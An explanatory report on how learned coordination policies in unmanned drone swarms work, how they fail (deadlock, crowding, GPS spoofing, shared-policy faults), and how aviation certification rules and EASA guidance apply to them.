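# Explainability and certification of learned coordination in unmanned vehicle swarms

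## Background: swarms, learned policies, certification and explanation

A swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that coordinate mainly through local sensing and messages, without a central controller directing each one. The vehicles may be boats or ground robots, but most of the technical work concerns small aircraft. Engineers can write the coordination rules by hand, but increasingly they train neural networks instead, rewarding simulated vehicles for good joint results until useful group behaviour appears. With a trained network, nobody can trace a decision, such as one drone turning back and another taking over its search area, to a specific line of code.

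That is a problem for the authority that must approve the swarm and the operator who must rely on it. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the rules that apply to it. Explainability research tries to give people an account of why a trained system acted as it did or what it will do next. It is unsettled how much explainability research can contribute to certification.

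### Swarms and centrally controlled fleets

In *Trustworthiness in multi-agent UAV systems*, a review of research, Le, Minghim and colleagues (2024) classify groups of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) by who makes the decisions. In a centralised group, the vehicles send their information to a control centre, which makes all the decisions, while in a decentralised group they share information directly with each other and solve the problem together. A central planner is easier to inspect because one program holds the whole plan, but the group depends on that program and on the radio link to it.

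Ukraine's army uses a centralised multi-drone system at the front, which is not a swarm by the definition above. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes how an operator marks an area on a map and the software calculates routes for the entire group so that the drones do not collide. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. According to the ministry, one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month.

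A genuine swarm exchanges information, redistributes targets after losses and changes its behaviour as a group. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that a hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, not a swarm. The article also describes a middle case, in which drones follow synchronised plans without communicating. This can look like a swarm from the ground, but the coordination comes from the planning. These distinctions suggest a practical test for a swarm, which is to cut the link to the control station, remove one drone and watch whether the others take over its work.

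### What it means for coordination to be learned

Decentralised coordination does not have to involve learning. Le and colleagues list global optimisation, game theory and heuristics alongside machine learning as ways for a group to make decisions. Flocking is a classic example of hand-written rules: each drone keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their heading and stays near the middle of the group. Anyone can read these rules, although the collective motion they produce may surprise their designer.

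Learned coordination replaces the rule with a policy, a function that turns what a vehicle observes into its next action. Here the policy is usually a neural network. Suppose six drones have to search a hillside for a lost hiker. Each drone observes its own position, its camera image and any messages from drones within radio range, and its action is a change of speed or direction. The developers choose a reward, a number that scores what happens, such as one point for every newly searched patch of ground and minus 100 for a collision. They simulate a very large number of searches and adjust the networks so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. If training works, the drones spread out without being told to, because doing so earns points.

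Each drone sees only part of the hillside, and this partial observation is what makes the problem hard. Researchers usually state it as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, takes as the form of the cooperative problem. A common way to write it is

$$\langle I,\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; T,\; R,\; \{\Omega_i\},\; O,\; \gamma \rangle$$

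Here *I* is the set of drones and *S* the set of possible states of the world, including every drone's position, the wind and the hiker's location. *A*ᵢ is the set of actions available to drone *i*. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and all the drones' actions; "Markov" means that, given these, nothing earlier affects that probability. *R* is a single reward shared by the whole team. Ωᵢ is the set of observations drone *i* might make, *O* gives their probabilities, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A solution is one policy per drone, chosen to maximize the team's expected total reward. Exact solutions are practical only for very small problems, so developers train networks instead, usually without proof that the resulting policies are the best available.

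The policy itself takes one more symbol. In the notation of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drone *i* chooses its action by

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$$

Each drone draws its action from a probability distribution that depends only on its own observation *o*ᵢ, not directly on the state of the world. Many policies also give the drone some memory of its own earlier observations, which helps when a neighbour disappears behind a ridge.

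Training need not work under the same restriction. Amato groups methods by which stages they centralise. Some centralise both training and execution, which assumes something like fast, free and perfect communication in flight. Others centralise neither, and so make the fewest assumptions. The most common methods centralise only training, which is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of road and traffic applications, also calls this approach dominant, and says it makes learning steadier and improves credit assignment, the estimate of whose action earned the shared reward.

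It typically uses a second network, the critic. During training, the critic may receive the true state and the actions of all the drones, which it uses to estimate how much reward will follow. The training program uses that estimate to correct each drone's policy. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that training can use any information that will be missing in flight, including the other drones' policies, and notes that training usually takes place in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use this privileged information, provided that the policies do not rely on it, because the critic is not used during execution.

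The critic's estimate is the closest thing to a judgement of the team's joint action, but the critic does not run on the vehicles. In flight, six policies each respond to their own observations, and no component contains the team's plan. An engineer could later run the critic on recorded flights, if the records were complete enough, but it would only predict reward, not explain why the vehicles acted as they did.

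### Verification, validation, assurance and certification

Suppose a fire service wants to buy the six search drones, and one of its requirements is that no two of them may come within two metres of each other. Verification means checking whether the swarm meets that requirement. Validation means checking whether the requirements are the right ones, including whether two metres is enough in gusting wind and whether a swarm that meets every requirement finds hikers.

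With a learned swarm, the reward complicates both. Developers train the swarm on a score that they hope will stand in for the requirement, and the penalty of 100 points discourages collisions without forbidding them. A close pass with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision lowers the score by a tenth of a point on average. Leaving aside the searching that the wrecked drones would have done, training will favour the pass if it gains one extra patch of ground. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the swarm keeps its distance, so somebody has to check the distance separately.

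Assurance is the planned work of producing justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. It includes verification and validation, as well as keeping records such as which version of the network flew in which test. Developers often present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument holds only within the operational domain, meaning the declared conditions of place, weather, swarm size and communications. For example, evidence that six drones are safe with good radio contact does not by itself show that twelve are safe under jamming.

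The authority decides whether to certify a system. A developer can do thorough assurance work and still not obtain certification, for instance because the rules make no provision for learned software. These rules differ between civil and military aviation. A certificate records a finding that the system met the applicable rules, not that accidents cannot happen.

### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

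Le and colleagues define explainability as the ability of models to produce understandable explanations of their judgements and behaviour that people trust. The definition does not distinguish clear or trusted explanations from correct ones, and people may well trust a clear explanation that is wrong. It also omits fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does.

Some models are readable by design. For example, a drone might follow a short decision tree that makes it climb if a neighbour is within five metres and otherwise fly to the nearest unsearched patch. The tree is the policy, so a person who reads it correctly knows what the drone will do. A neural network can instead be left in control and explained afterwards. One method fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network; another estimates which inputs most influenced a decision. These explanations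 may not match what the network does, so their fidelity has to be measured. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 95 decisions out of 100, the other five may be the near-collisions, which an inspector most needs to understand.

Explanations also differ in scope. An investigator may ask why drone 4 turned back at 14:07, while a certifying authority wants to know under what conditions any drone turns back, which is a question about the whole policy. It is hard to answer that question from explanations of single decisions, because whoever chose which decisions to explain may have left out the dangerous case.

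Even a complete account of each vehicle's policy can fail to explain how a swarm behaves. Suppose every drone follows the simple rule "fly to the nearest unsearched patch, but give way to a drone that is heading there". Two drones approach the same patch, notice each other at the same moment and both give way. The patch is now free, so both turn towards it again. They may repeat this until their batteries run down, although each is obeying the rule. This behaviour is emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction between the drones and is not specified in either one.

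Le and colleagues say that, in general, interactions become harder to understand and explain as the number of agents grows, and that trustworthiness then has to cover the group's policies as well as each individual output. The summary in their review lists four works on explainability, but as the review describes them, none explains a joint decision by several drones. One discusses explanation methods for 6G mobile networks, one uses if-then rules to explain how UAVs adjust their routes, and two concern classifiers of radio jamming and of drone types.

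### Swarms in use in 2026, and what their makers disclose

The clearest operational examples are small military deployments. Militarnyi describes combat operations in Ukraine that coordinate three, eight or at most twenty-five drones, and judges that neither side has swarms at scale. Russia launches hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but they generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they reassign targets among themselves in flight.

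On the Ukrainian side, Militarnyi singles out Styx, a system from the software company Swarmer. An operator sets the mission and target area, and the drones can divide reconnaissance and strike roles, adjust their routes and react to losses. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that software helps pick the drone best placed to continue, based on location, payload and chance of survival, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. They say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but it is unclear from this figure how many involved drones coordinating with each other.

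Other systems are in trials or demonstrations:

- In November 2026 American combat drones flew in formation and carried out air-combat tactics under Hivemind, software from the company Shield AI, as Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported.
- Hivemind also steered drone boats that identified and escorted a vessel off Taiwan, according to TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats*.
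- The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which aims to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.
- The Finnish company Patria showed its SWARMR system at a closed event, which Singsit (2026), in *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*, covered in December.

In civil use, the most familiar large groups are drone light shows. Software normally works out their flight paths before take-off, so they belong with the planned fleets. The civil applications that Le and colleagues review, such as drones that relay radio signals or collect data, are largely research proposals.

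Many makers do not say publicly whether their systems' coordination is learned, scripted or planned. The label "AI-enabled", used for Patria's system, does not show which, because a drone may use a trained network to recognise a vehicle in a camera image, or to fly like a skilled pilot, while a hand-written program divides the tasks. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms* that Shield AI and the Singaporean firm ST Engineering had agreed to use artificial intelligence to optimise how drones interact with each other. That wording is closer to describing coordination, but optimisation need not mean a learned policy either.

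Swarmer has disclosed slightly more, stating in a company release that its mission data "informs its machine-learning models" and helps to replicate the performance of advanced pilots. Piloting is mostly the skill of flying one vehicle, so the statement is equally consistent with learned coordination and with learned flying combined with hand-written task division.

A demonstration in Maryland by the company Auterion shows how much of the division of labour can come from a person. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian rendering of a Bloomberg article, describes an operator who picked five spots on the camera image of a tank and pressed one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres autonomously, each locked on to its assigned spot, with no need to negotiate targets among themselves.

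A buyer who wants to know what kind of swarm is on offer therefore has to ask which decisions come from a trained network. The US Department of War's programme for directing mixed fleets partly addresses such questions. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the programme's evaluation looked for software that lets operators "task, manage and understand" autonomous systems. It is difficult to say what an operator or inspector would have to understand. An authority needs grounds for believing that the swarm will stay safe across its operational domain, including in untested situations. An operator needs to know when to rely on the swarm and when to step in, so that trust matches its reliability at that moment. What must be known about a learned swarm before someone may rightly approve it or rely on it, and does explanation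 supply any of that knowledge?

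## How a learned swarm decides, and how it fails

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy that steers groups of quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, through several kinds of mission. Every drone runs the same policy on its own observations. In longer missions, such as exploring an area, a conventional planner sets the goals and the policy controls the motion.

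### From the designers' objective to an action

Zhou and colleagues express what they want from the swarm as one number, the energy *H(X)*, where *X* is the state of the whole swarm. Lower is better. The energy is a sum of terms for single drones and terms for pairs of drones:

$$H(X) = \sum_i \psi_i + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij}$$

The term ψᵢ penalises drone *i* for straying from the target, flying at the wrong speed or approaching an obstacle. The term ψᵢⱼ penalises two neighbouring drones for getting too close, drifting apart or flying at different velocities. For a new mission, the designers reweight these terms and add guidance for the task. They left out terms involving three or more drones to keep the calculation manageable.

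This form comes from the Gibbs random field, a statistical model in which the probability of a state is proportional to *e* raised to the power −*H(X)*. A state with one unit less energy is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. The model's probabilities do not measure how often the trained swarm will come close to a collision.

To get a reward for training, the designers reverse the sign: *R* = −*H(X)*. A drone cannot observe the whole swarm, so each one receives a local version, in which *N*ᵢ is the set of its neighbours:

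$$r_i = -\Big(\psi_i + \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j \in N_i} \psi_{ij}\Big)$$

Training is decentralised here as well as execution, so there is no critic with a view of the whole team.

In flight, each drone bases its decisions on its own state, the states and previous actions of neighbours within range, and the distance to obstacles in each of several directions. The software divides distances by a reference spacing, so an object two spacings away gives the same distance value for a 29-gram indoor drone as for a larger outdoor one.

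An attention mechanism then combines the information about the six nearest neighbours. A trained part of the network gives each neighbour a score, and the software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, a neighbour on a converging path might get 0.5 and the other five 0.1 each. The designers set the number of weights, but training determined what makes a neighbour score highly.

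The last step blends four specialist policies, for traversal, racing, formation and tracking. Zhou and colleagues trained these separately and then froze them, meaning that their internal numbers no longer change. A small gating network takes the drone's local situation *o* and the commanded task *c*, and gives each specialist π_e a weight *G*_e:

$$\pi_U(o,c) = \sum_e G_e(o,c)\,\pi_e(o)$$

Suppose the traversal specialist gives braking a probability of 0.7, the racing specialist gives it 0.1, and the gate weights the two specialists 0.6 and 0.4. The blended probability of braking is then 0.46. The drone takes the action with the highest blended probability, usually a fixed-size acceleration in some direction. Early in the gate's training, an extra penalty tied its weights to the commanded task, but this penalty faded, so the weights came to depend more on local conditions. The racing specialist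 may therefore influence the drone's action even when the operator has commanded a formation.

### How well the policy performed

In simulation, Zhou and colleagues flew 10 to 100 drones past 10 to 50 obstacles, with ten random seeds for each setting. Success rates were about 0.96 to 1.00, and each drone needed 1 to 10 milliseconds per decision regardless of swarm size. One rule-based controller's success rate fell below 0.10 among dense obstacles. Two controllers that compute an optimal path in flight were safe in sparse settings but performed worse in crowded ones, where their optimisation problems had no feasible solution.

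If each seed stands for one run, a rate of 0.96 must be a share of drones rather than of whole runs, because a share of ten runs can only be a multiple of 0.1. The difference matters in a large swarm because if each of 100 drones succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would succeed in fewer than 2% of runs.

The real flights used at most 16 drones. Eight small quadrotors flew through a series of indoor gates and stayed close to their intended spacing of half a metre, except where a corridor stretched the group. In a faster race through five circular gates, they reached 2 metres per second, and the gap between drones shrank almost to the collision threshold of 5 centimetres. Larger drones flew through woodland without GPS or retraining, and did not collide.

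The policy also coped with the loss of drones. Eight drones exploring an area covered 97.7% of it within 50 seconds. When one drone in each of two subgroups failed, the remaining drones still covered 98.2%, and when a whole subgroup dropped out, the other covered 91.1%. But Zhou and colleagues say they have no formal safety guarantee for severely degraded sensing, communication or positioning.

### Why the energy is readable and the policy is not

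An engineer can read the energy terms and see that the designers penalised close passes. In some older controllers, those terms are enough to predict a drone's next move, because the drone computes the energy in flight and moves in the direction that lowers it fastest. Zhou and colleagues use the energy only in training. Their drones fly using trained networks, and an engineer can print every number in those networks without finding a rule such as "brake if a neighbour is within 20 centimetres". The engineer therefore can't tell from the collision term alone whether the drones avoid collisions.

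The attention weights are themselves partly opaque. The software can display them at every moment, but they don't explain the policy's decisions, because a weight shows only how much a neighbour's information counted, not what the policy did with it. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, trained a navigation policy for palm-sized drones and found that it did not automatically attend to the obstacle readings when an obstacle came within sensor range. One drone flying alongside an obstacle put more weight on its neighbours. That may have been sensible, but nobody could have predicted it from the design. Zhou and colleagues' drones exchange quantities with a plain meaning, such as position and velocity. In some other systems, training also determines what the messages contain, and a drone may send a list of numbers that helped the team score well but has no agreed meaning.

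Interaction between the drones also produces emergent behaviour. When an obstacle approached Zhou and colleagues' swarm, the group split in two, passed on both sides and joined up again. No energy term specifies splitting, and nobody commanded it. To explain it, an engineer would have to trace, step by step, how each drone's movement changed what the others observed.

Finally, the reward may not match the designers' requirements. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes this mismatch as common. The local reward above has it because it averages over neighbours, so the penalty for the same close pass with one drone is a sixth as large when there are six neighbours as when there is one. Zhou and colleagues prove that the averaged version has the same resting arrangement as the total over all pairs, a triangular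 lattice, but a swarm squeezing through a gate is not at rest. The shrinking gaps between drones in the race are consistent with a penalty that the reward for speed can outweigh.

Readable terms help with this last problem more than with the others. A reviewer can spot the averaging in the written terms before any flight, and testers can compute the energy from flight records to find when it rose sharply. They would then know which moments to examine, but not why the policy acted as it did.

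### Conditions, numbers and density that training did not cover

Training rewards a policy for how it behaves in the situations the simulator produces. The policy may also act well in other situations, but it was not trained to. For example, Chiu and colleagues' simulated obstacles all stand from floor to ceiling, so their software keeps only the middle row of each depth image. A branch that crossed the flight path above or below that row would not appear in the drone's observations.

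A learned swarm can leave its training conditions without failing, as the woodland flights show, but the point at which it will fail is seldom known beforehand. Chiu and colleagues kept their benchmark flights at 0.5 metres per second, the average speed in training, to stay well within what the policy had learned.

Swarm size changes during ordinary use because drones break down. Many networks have a fixed number of input slots, one per teammate, so the software must fill the slot of a lost drone with something. If the slot holds a relative position and the software fills it with zeros, the network receives the same input as it would for a teammate in exactly the same place as the observing drone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (Lamenza, de Souza and Endler, 2026) avoids this by marking which slots hold working drones. In its simulations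 of drones collecting readings from ground sensors, one policy worked across different team sizes and after permanent losses. Including drone losses in training brought no consistent benefit. But the simulation immediately removes a failed drone from its teammates' observations, whereas a real swarm must first work out whether a silent drone has crashed or only lost its radio.

Adding drones causes a different problem, crowding. Chiu and colleagues sent between 8 and 24 simulated drones across an obstacle field and counted success in two ways:

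| Task and measure | 8 drones | 24 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing in straight lines: drones that arrived without a collision | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| Crossing in straight lines: runs in which every drone did | 88% | 16% |
| Swapping sides: runs in which every drone arrived without a collision | 48% | 6% |

If the 24 drones in the straight crossing had failed independently, only about 5% of runs would have succeeded completely. In fact 16% did, so failures were clustered in certain runs, which is expected because a single collision involves two drones. A buyer who sees only the per-drone figure would think the larger swarm is slightly worse, even though 84% of its runs had at least one failure.

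### Lost messages, false messages and faults that spread

Learned swarms have performed fairly well when messages are lost or sent less often. In *AC-MASAC* (2026), each simulated drone missed a teammate's update with a set probability at every time step. The formation became less precise as that probability rose, but the drones did not collide or scatter. When Chiu and colleagues cut the message rate from 50 per second to 5, the share of fully successful straight crossings fell from 88.0% to 87.8%.

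Both results come from mild conditions. At half a metre per second, a drone moves 10 centimetres, roughly its own width, between messages sent five times a second. At 15 metres per second, it would move 3 metres. Random message losses are also easier to tolerate than jamming, which can block messages from every teammate for minutes.

A false message is more dangerous than a missing one because the receiving drone treats it as valid. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) searches for cases in which a false GPS position on one drone makes another crash. In one example, five drones fly towards a destination and drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right. An attacker shifts drone 4's GPS position, so drone 4 moves to the right and reports a wrong position to the others. The gap between the two drones appears to widen, and the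 rule that holds the group together pulls drone 5 towards drone 4. This pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle, so drone 5 hits the obstacle. Drone 4 is unharmed, which makes the cause hard to find afterwards. Shifts of 5 or 10 metres were enough to cause crashes, and many defences designed for single drones ignore errors of that size as ordinary GPS inaccuracy.

Yao and colleagues' more general search tool found such weaknesses in two well-known swarm algorithms, with average success rates of 60.2% and 86.5% and higher rates in larger swarms. People wrote both algorithms by hand, with rules anyone can read, so learning did not cause these failures. They arise because each drone acts on what its neighbours report, as drones in learned swarms also do. An earlier version of the tool found weaknesses in 48.8% of cases with one algorithm and none with the other, so a search that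 finds nothing may reflect the search method rather than the safety of the swarm.

A learned team can fail in a similar way without an attacker. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several drones carry one load on cables, and one of them fails in flight. The others compensated under a policy with partial observations, but under a policy that observed everything, the team began to oscillate strongly and the suspended drone repeatedly hit the ground. A likely reason is that the second policy takes the failed drone's motion as an input, and that motion was unlike anything in training. A fault in one drone can affect its teammates in more ways when they have more information about it.

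### Deadlock and other failures to cooperate

In a deadlock, drones block each other or themselves and stop making progress, though nothing has broken. The rule-based controller that did so badly in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark seems to have caused deadlocks because its pushes away from obstacles and neighbours cancelled out.

Training can produce a similar result through the reward. Chiu and colleagues normally add a safety reward only late in training, once the drones can fly. When they applied it from the start, the drones never hit each other in the straight crossing, but 57% of runs remained incomplete, compared with none under the normal schedule. It is unclear how many of the drones in those runs were blocking one another and how many were just too cautious, but the worse policy would have scored better on a test that counted only collisions between drones. Leaving the safety reward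 out raised the rate of collisions between drones from 0.10 to 0.26 when they had to swap sides.

Drones that run identical policies risk deadlock. Two drones that meet in mirror-image positions receive mirror-image observations. If each then takes its most probable action, as the drones did in Zhou and colleagues' flights, both may swerve or wait in the same way. Small differences in sensor noise usually break this symmetry. Lamenza and colleagues also give each drone its own identifier as an input, so identical networks can act differently.

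Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as one caused by agents making incompatible choices, rather than by any single agent's inability to act well. They looked for such failures in four simple computer games, not in drones. The trained teams scored exceptionally badly in at most 5.6% of runs from random starting positions. The researchers then set a failure threshold that about 5% of runs from random starts met, and used a search program to look for worse starting positions. In a game where four agents must spread out over four landmarks, 27% of runs from the positions the program selected were failures.

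They also tested disagreement between agents as a warning sign of failure. Each agent's network estimates the reward still to come, and because the agents share the reward, their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent expects 100 and another 20, the team may be about to fail. In a two-agent game, combining this signal with the search raised the share of runs that failed from 5% to 23% and required less than a fifth as many runs. The signal did not help in every game, and in one three-agent team it picked out runs that went better than average. A low score also does not distinguish a clash between the agents' choices from poor play by one agent.

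### One policy on every drone

Chiu and colleagues train one policy and copy it to every drone, and Lamenza and colleagues' drones also share a policy. Sharing a policy reduces the training needed, but it weakens a common argument for swarms, which is that the other drones can take over when one fails. If each drone misjudges a certain kind of gust once in a thousand flights, two drones that fail independently would both misjudge it once in a million flights. Two drones that run the same network and fly into the same gust may both misjudge it close to once in a thousand flights. An attacker who poisons the training could also plant a flaw that makes the drones fail together.

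The best-documented example of a shared weakness comes from a light show whose drones used no learning. In July 2023, 500 identical drones took off for a display over the harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the wind was more than twice the drones' limit of 8 metres per second. The drones followed timed waypoints about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. Once the wind pushed them off their positions, they collided, left the permitted area and triggered automatic safety modes, which brought most of them down. The software displayed the wind speed on the pilot's screen, but the pilot did not know it was there.

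### The Vivid Sydney drone show

Another Australian show failed on 25 May 2026, at the Vivid Sydney festival. About 1,000 drones had taken off when 83 crashed into the harbour and six came down on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge, according to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The operator, Skymagic, blamed outside interference and cancelled the remaining shows. The ATSB's accident page (2026) classes the event as a collision with terrain and a data-link problem, and lists the final report as due in the last quarter of 2026. Until then, the explanation for the crash relies mainly on the operator's account.

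The Sydney display was almost certainly a planned fleet flying a script, although the ATSB and the press call it a swarm. In DroneDJ's *SKYMAGIC offers backstage view of its dazzling drone shows* (2022), a Skymagic employee explained that each of the company's drones flies its own pre-programmed path, and that the drones neither communicate with each other in the air nor have data on each other's positions. That interview predates the accident by four years, but documentation from Skybrush, which makes software for drone shows, describes the same practice.

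*A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), a commentary, uses the accident to discuss how autonomous aircraft must recognise a problem, weigh their options and choose a safe place to land. Air taxis will need these abilities, but the Sydney drones followed preset paths and safety procedures, so the accident is poor evidence about machines that make their own decisions.

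Some dangers of a swarm come from flying many aircraft at once, whether or not their behavior is learned. Dozens can fail within minutes, even without exchanging messages, if they depend on the same signals or have the same physical limits. Once drones respond to each other, a fault can also spread from one to the next and drones can block each other, under hand-written rules as well as learned ones. An authority would have to deal with these dangers even if every policy were perfectly readable.

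Learning adds uncertainty about where the limits are. In Melbourne the manufacturer had published a maximum wind speed, so investigators could compare it with the wind that evening and say what had gone wrong. A learned policy has no known limits for density, message delay or kind of obstacle unless somebody measures when its coordination breaks down. The energy terms don't specify these limits, which may change whenever the developers retrain the network.

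## What aviation and military rules ask of a learned swarm

Civil aviation authorities approve airborne software largely on evidence of how its developers built and checked it. They expect to trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it, which is impossible with a trained policy. European regulators and industry have been working on substitutes since about 2020, but the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is still a draft, and its first issue leaves out reinforcement learning.

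### From requirement to code, and where a network breaks the chain

Two industry documents shape the conventional process. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE, covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software. Authorities accept them as ways of complying with the binding airworthiness rules, but the documents are not law themselves. An applicant may propose another way but has to justify it.

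Engineers first assess how severe a failure of each function would be. The severity determines the function's development assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. They then break each requirement into smaller ones. If two search drones must never come within two metres of each other, one software requirement might be "when the predicted gap falls below three metres, accelerate away from the neighbour". A more detailed requirement specifies how to calculate the gap, a programmer writes the function, and a tester checks its output against the requirement.

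The developers must record links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds evidence that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Code that no test reaches may be left over or may do something that no requirement calls for.

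Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how machine learning undermines this process in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, all potential applicants for certification. The program that runs a neural network is ordinary software that multiplies and adds numbers, and it can be traced to a requirement to do so. But the network's weights, the numbers set by training, determine when a drone turns away. No engineer wrote a requirement for any of them, so they cannot be traced to the software requirements.

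Structural coverage also stops being informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A test with no neighbour in sight would run the same code as a near-collision. They add that a network responds consistently to similar inputs, so its outputs are not random. The difficulty is showing that those outputs meet the requirements.

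A swarm has another gap higher up the chain. ARP4754 breaks down the functions of a single aircraft, but the two-metre requirement concerns the distance between two aircraft. Engineers have to turn that requirement into requirements for each drone, then show that drones meeting them stay far enough apart when they react to each other. They would have to do this with hand-written rules too.

### Learning assurance and two kinds of explanation

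The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. According to its foreword, the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". It can still matter a great deal to an applicant, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how a particular project will show compliance.

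The paper sorts applications by how much they leave to the machine. In a summary for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as support for a person's work and decisions. A Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A planning tool that suggests search areas to an operator would be Level 1. The search swarm is at least Level 2 because its drones choose their own movements, and arguably Level 3 because nobody can supervise six policies that each make many decisions a second. The developer and EASA would have to settle the swarm's level early, because Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

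Learning assurance is EASA's replacement for the missing links to code. It means planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained model must also meet its requirements, cope with small disturbances and generalise, which means performing well on inputs it did not see in training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants have to:

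- choose and document data that suit the operational domain, without critical gaps
- test the model on independent data that reflect operational conditions
- give quantifiable bounds on how well it generalises
- show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft's computer did not degrade it
- keep records that link each version of the model to its data and training runs.

The operational domain partly replaces traceability. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on EASA's newer draft, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector who cannot connect an output to a rule can at least check that the output occurred within the declared conditions. For a swarm, these conditions would have to include the number of drones, their spacing and the delay in their messages. Chiu and colleagues' success rates fell steeply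 between 8 and 24 drones, so a declaration that is vague about swarm size could cover swarms that perform very differently.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Unlike Le and colleagues' definition, this one requires the explanation to be reliable. EASA then distinguishes explanations by who needs them:

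- **Development and post-operations explainability** serves engineers, certifiers and investigators. The *Concept Paper* puts it under AI assurance, along with data recording.
- **Operational explainability** serves pilots, controllers and other users while the system is running. The paper puts it under human factors.

An investigator who asks why drone 4 turned back needs its recorded observations and the version of the policy it was running. In a swarm, the investigator also needs the messages drone 4 received and its teammates' records, because the cause may lie in another aircraft. An operator watching the same event may need to know only that drone 4 has a low battery and that drone 5 will take over its area. A full account of the network would reach the operator too late and contain too much detail.

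EASA does not require a complete explanation for approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that where full insight into a model's logic is out of reach, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. They mention heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output, and rule extraction as possible techniques, but they give no minimum fidelity. EASA's 2026 summary describes transparency and explainability more broadly, as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". A good manual could supply the first three without explaining any individual decision.

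In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA says that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for the aviation uses under discussion. Applied literally, that would rule out the network in Zhou and colleagues' swarm, while EASA's approach could allow it if other safeguards were strong enough.

### The European proposals and the draft industry standard

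EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. It is not binding until EASA adopts a final version. In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper*, which it says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 (EASA, 2026).

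| Text | Status in late 2026 | Level of autonomy or assurance | Learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | Guidance | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Mainly supervised |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| *Concept Paper*, Issue 3 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds AI Level 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
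| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft industry standard | Up to development assurance level C | Supervised only |

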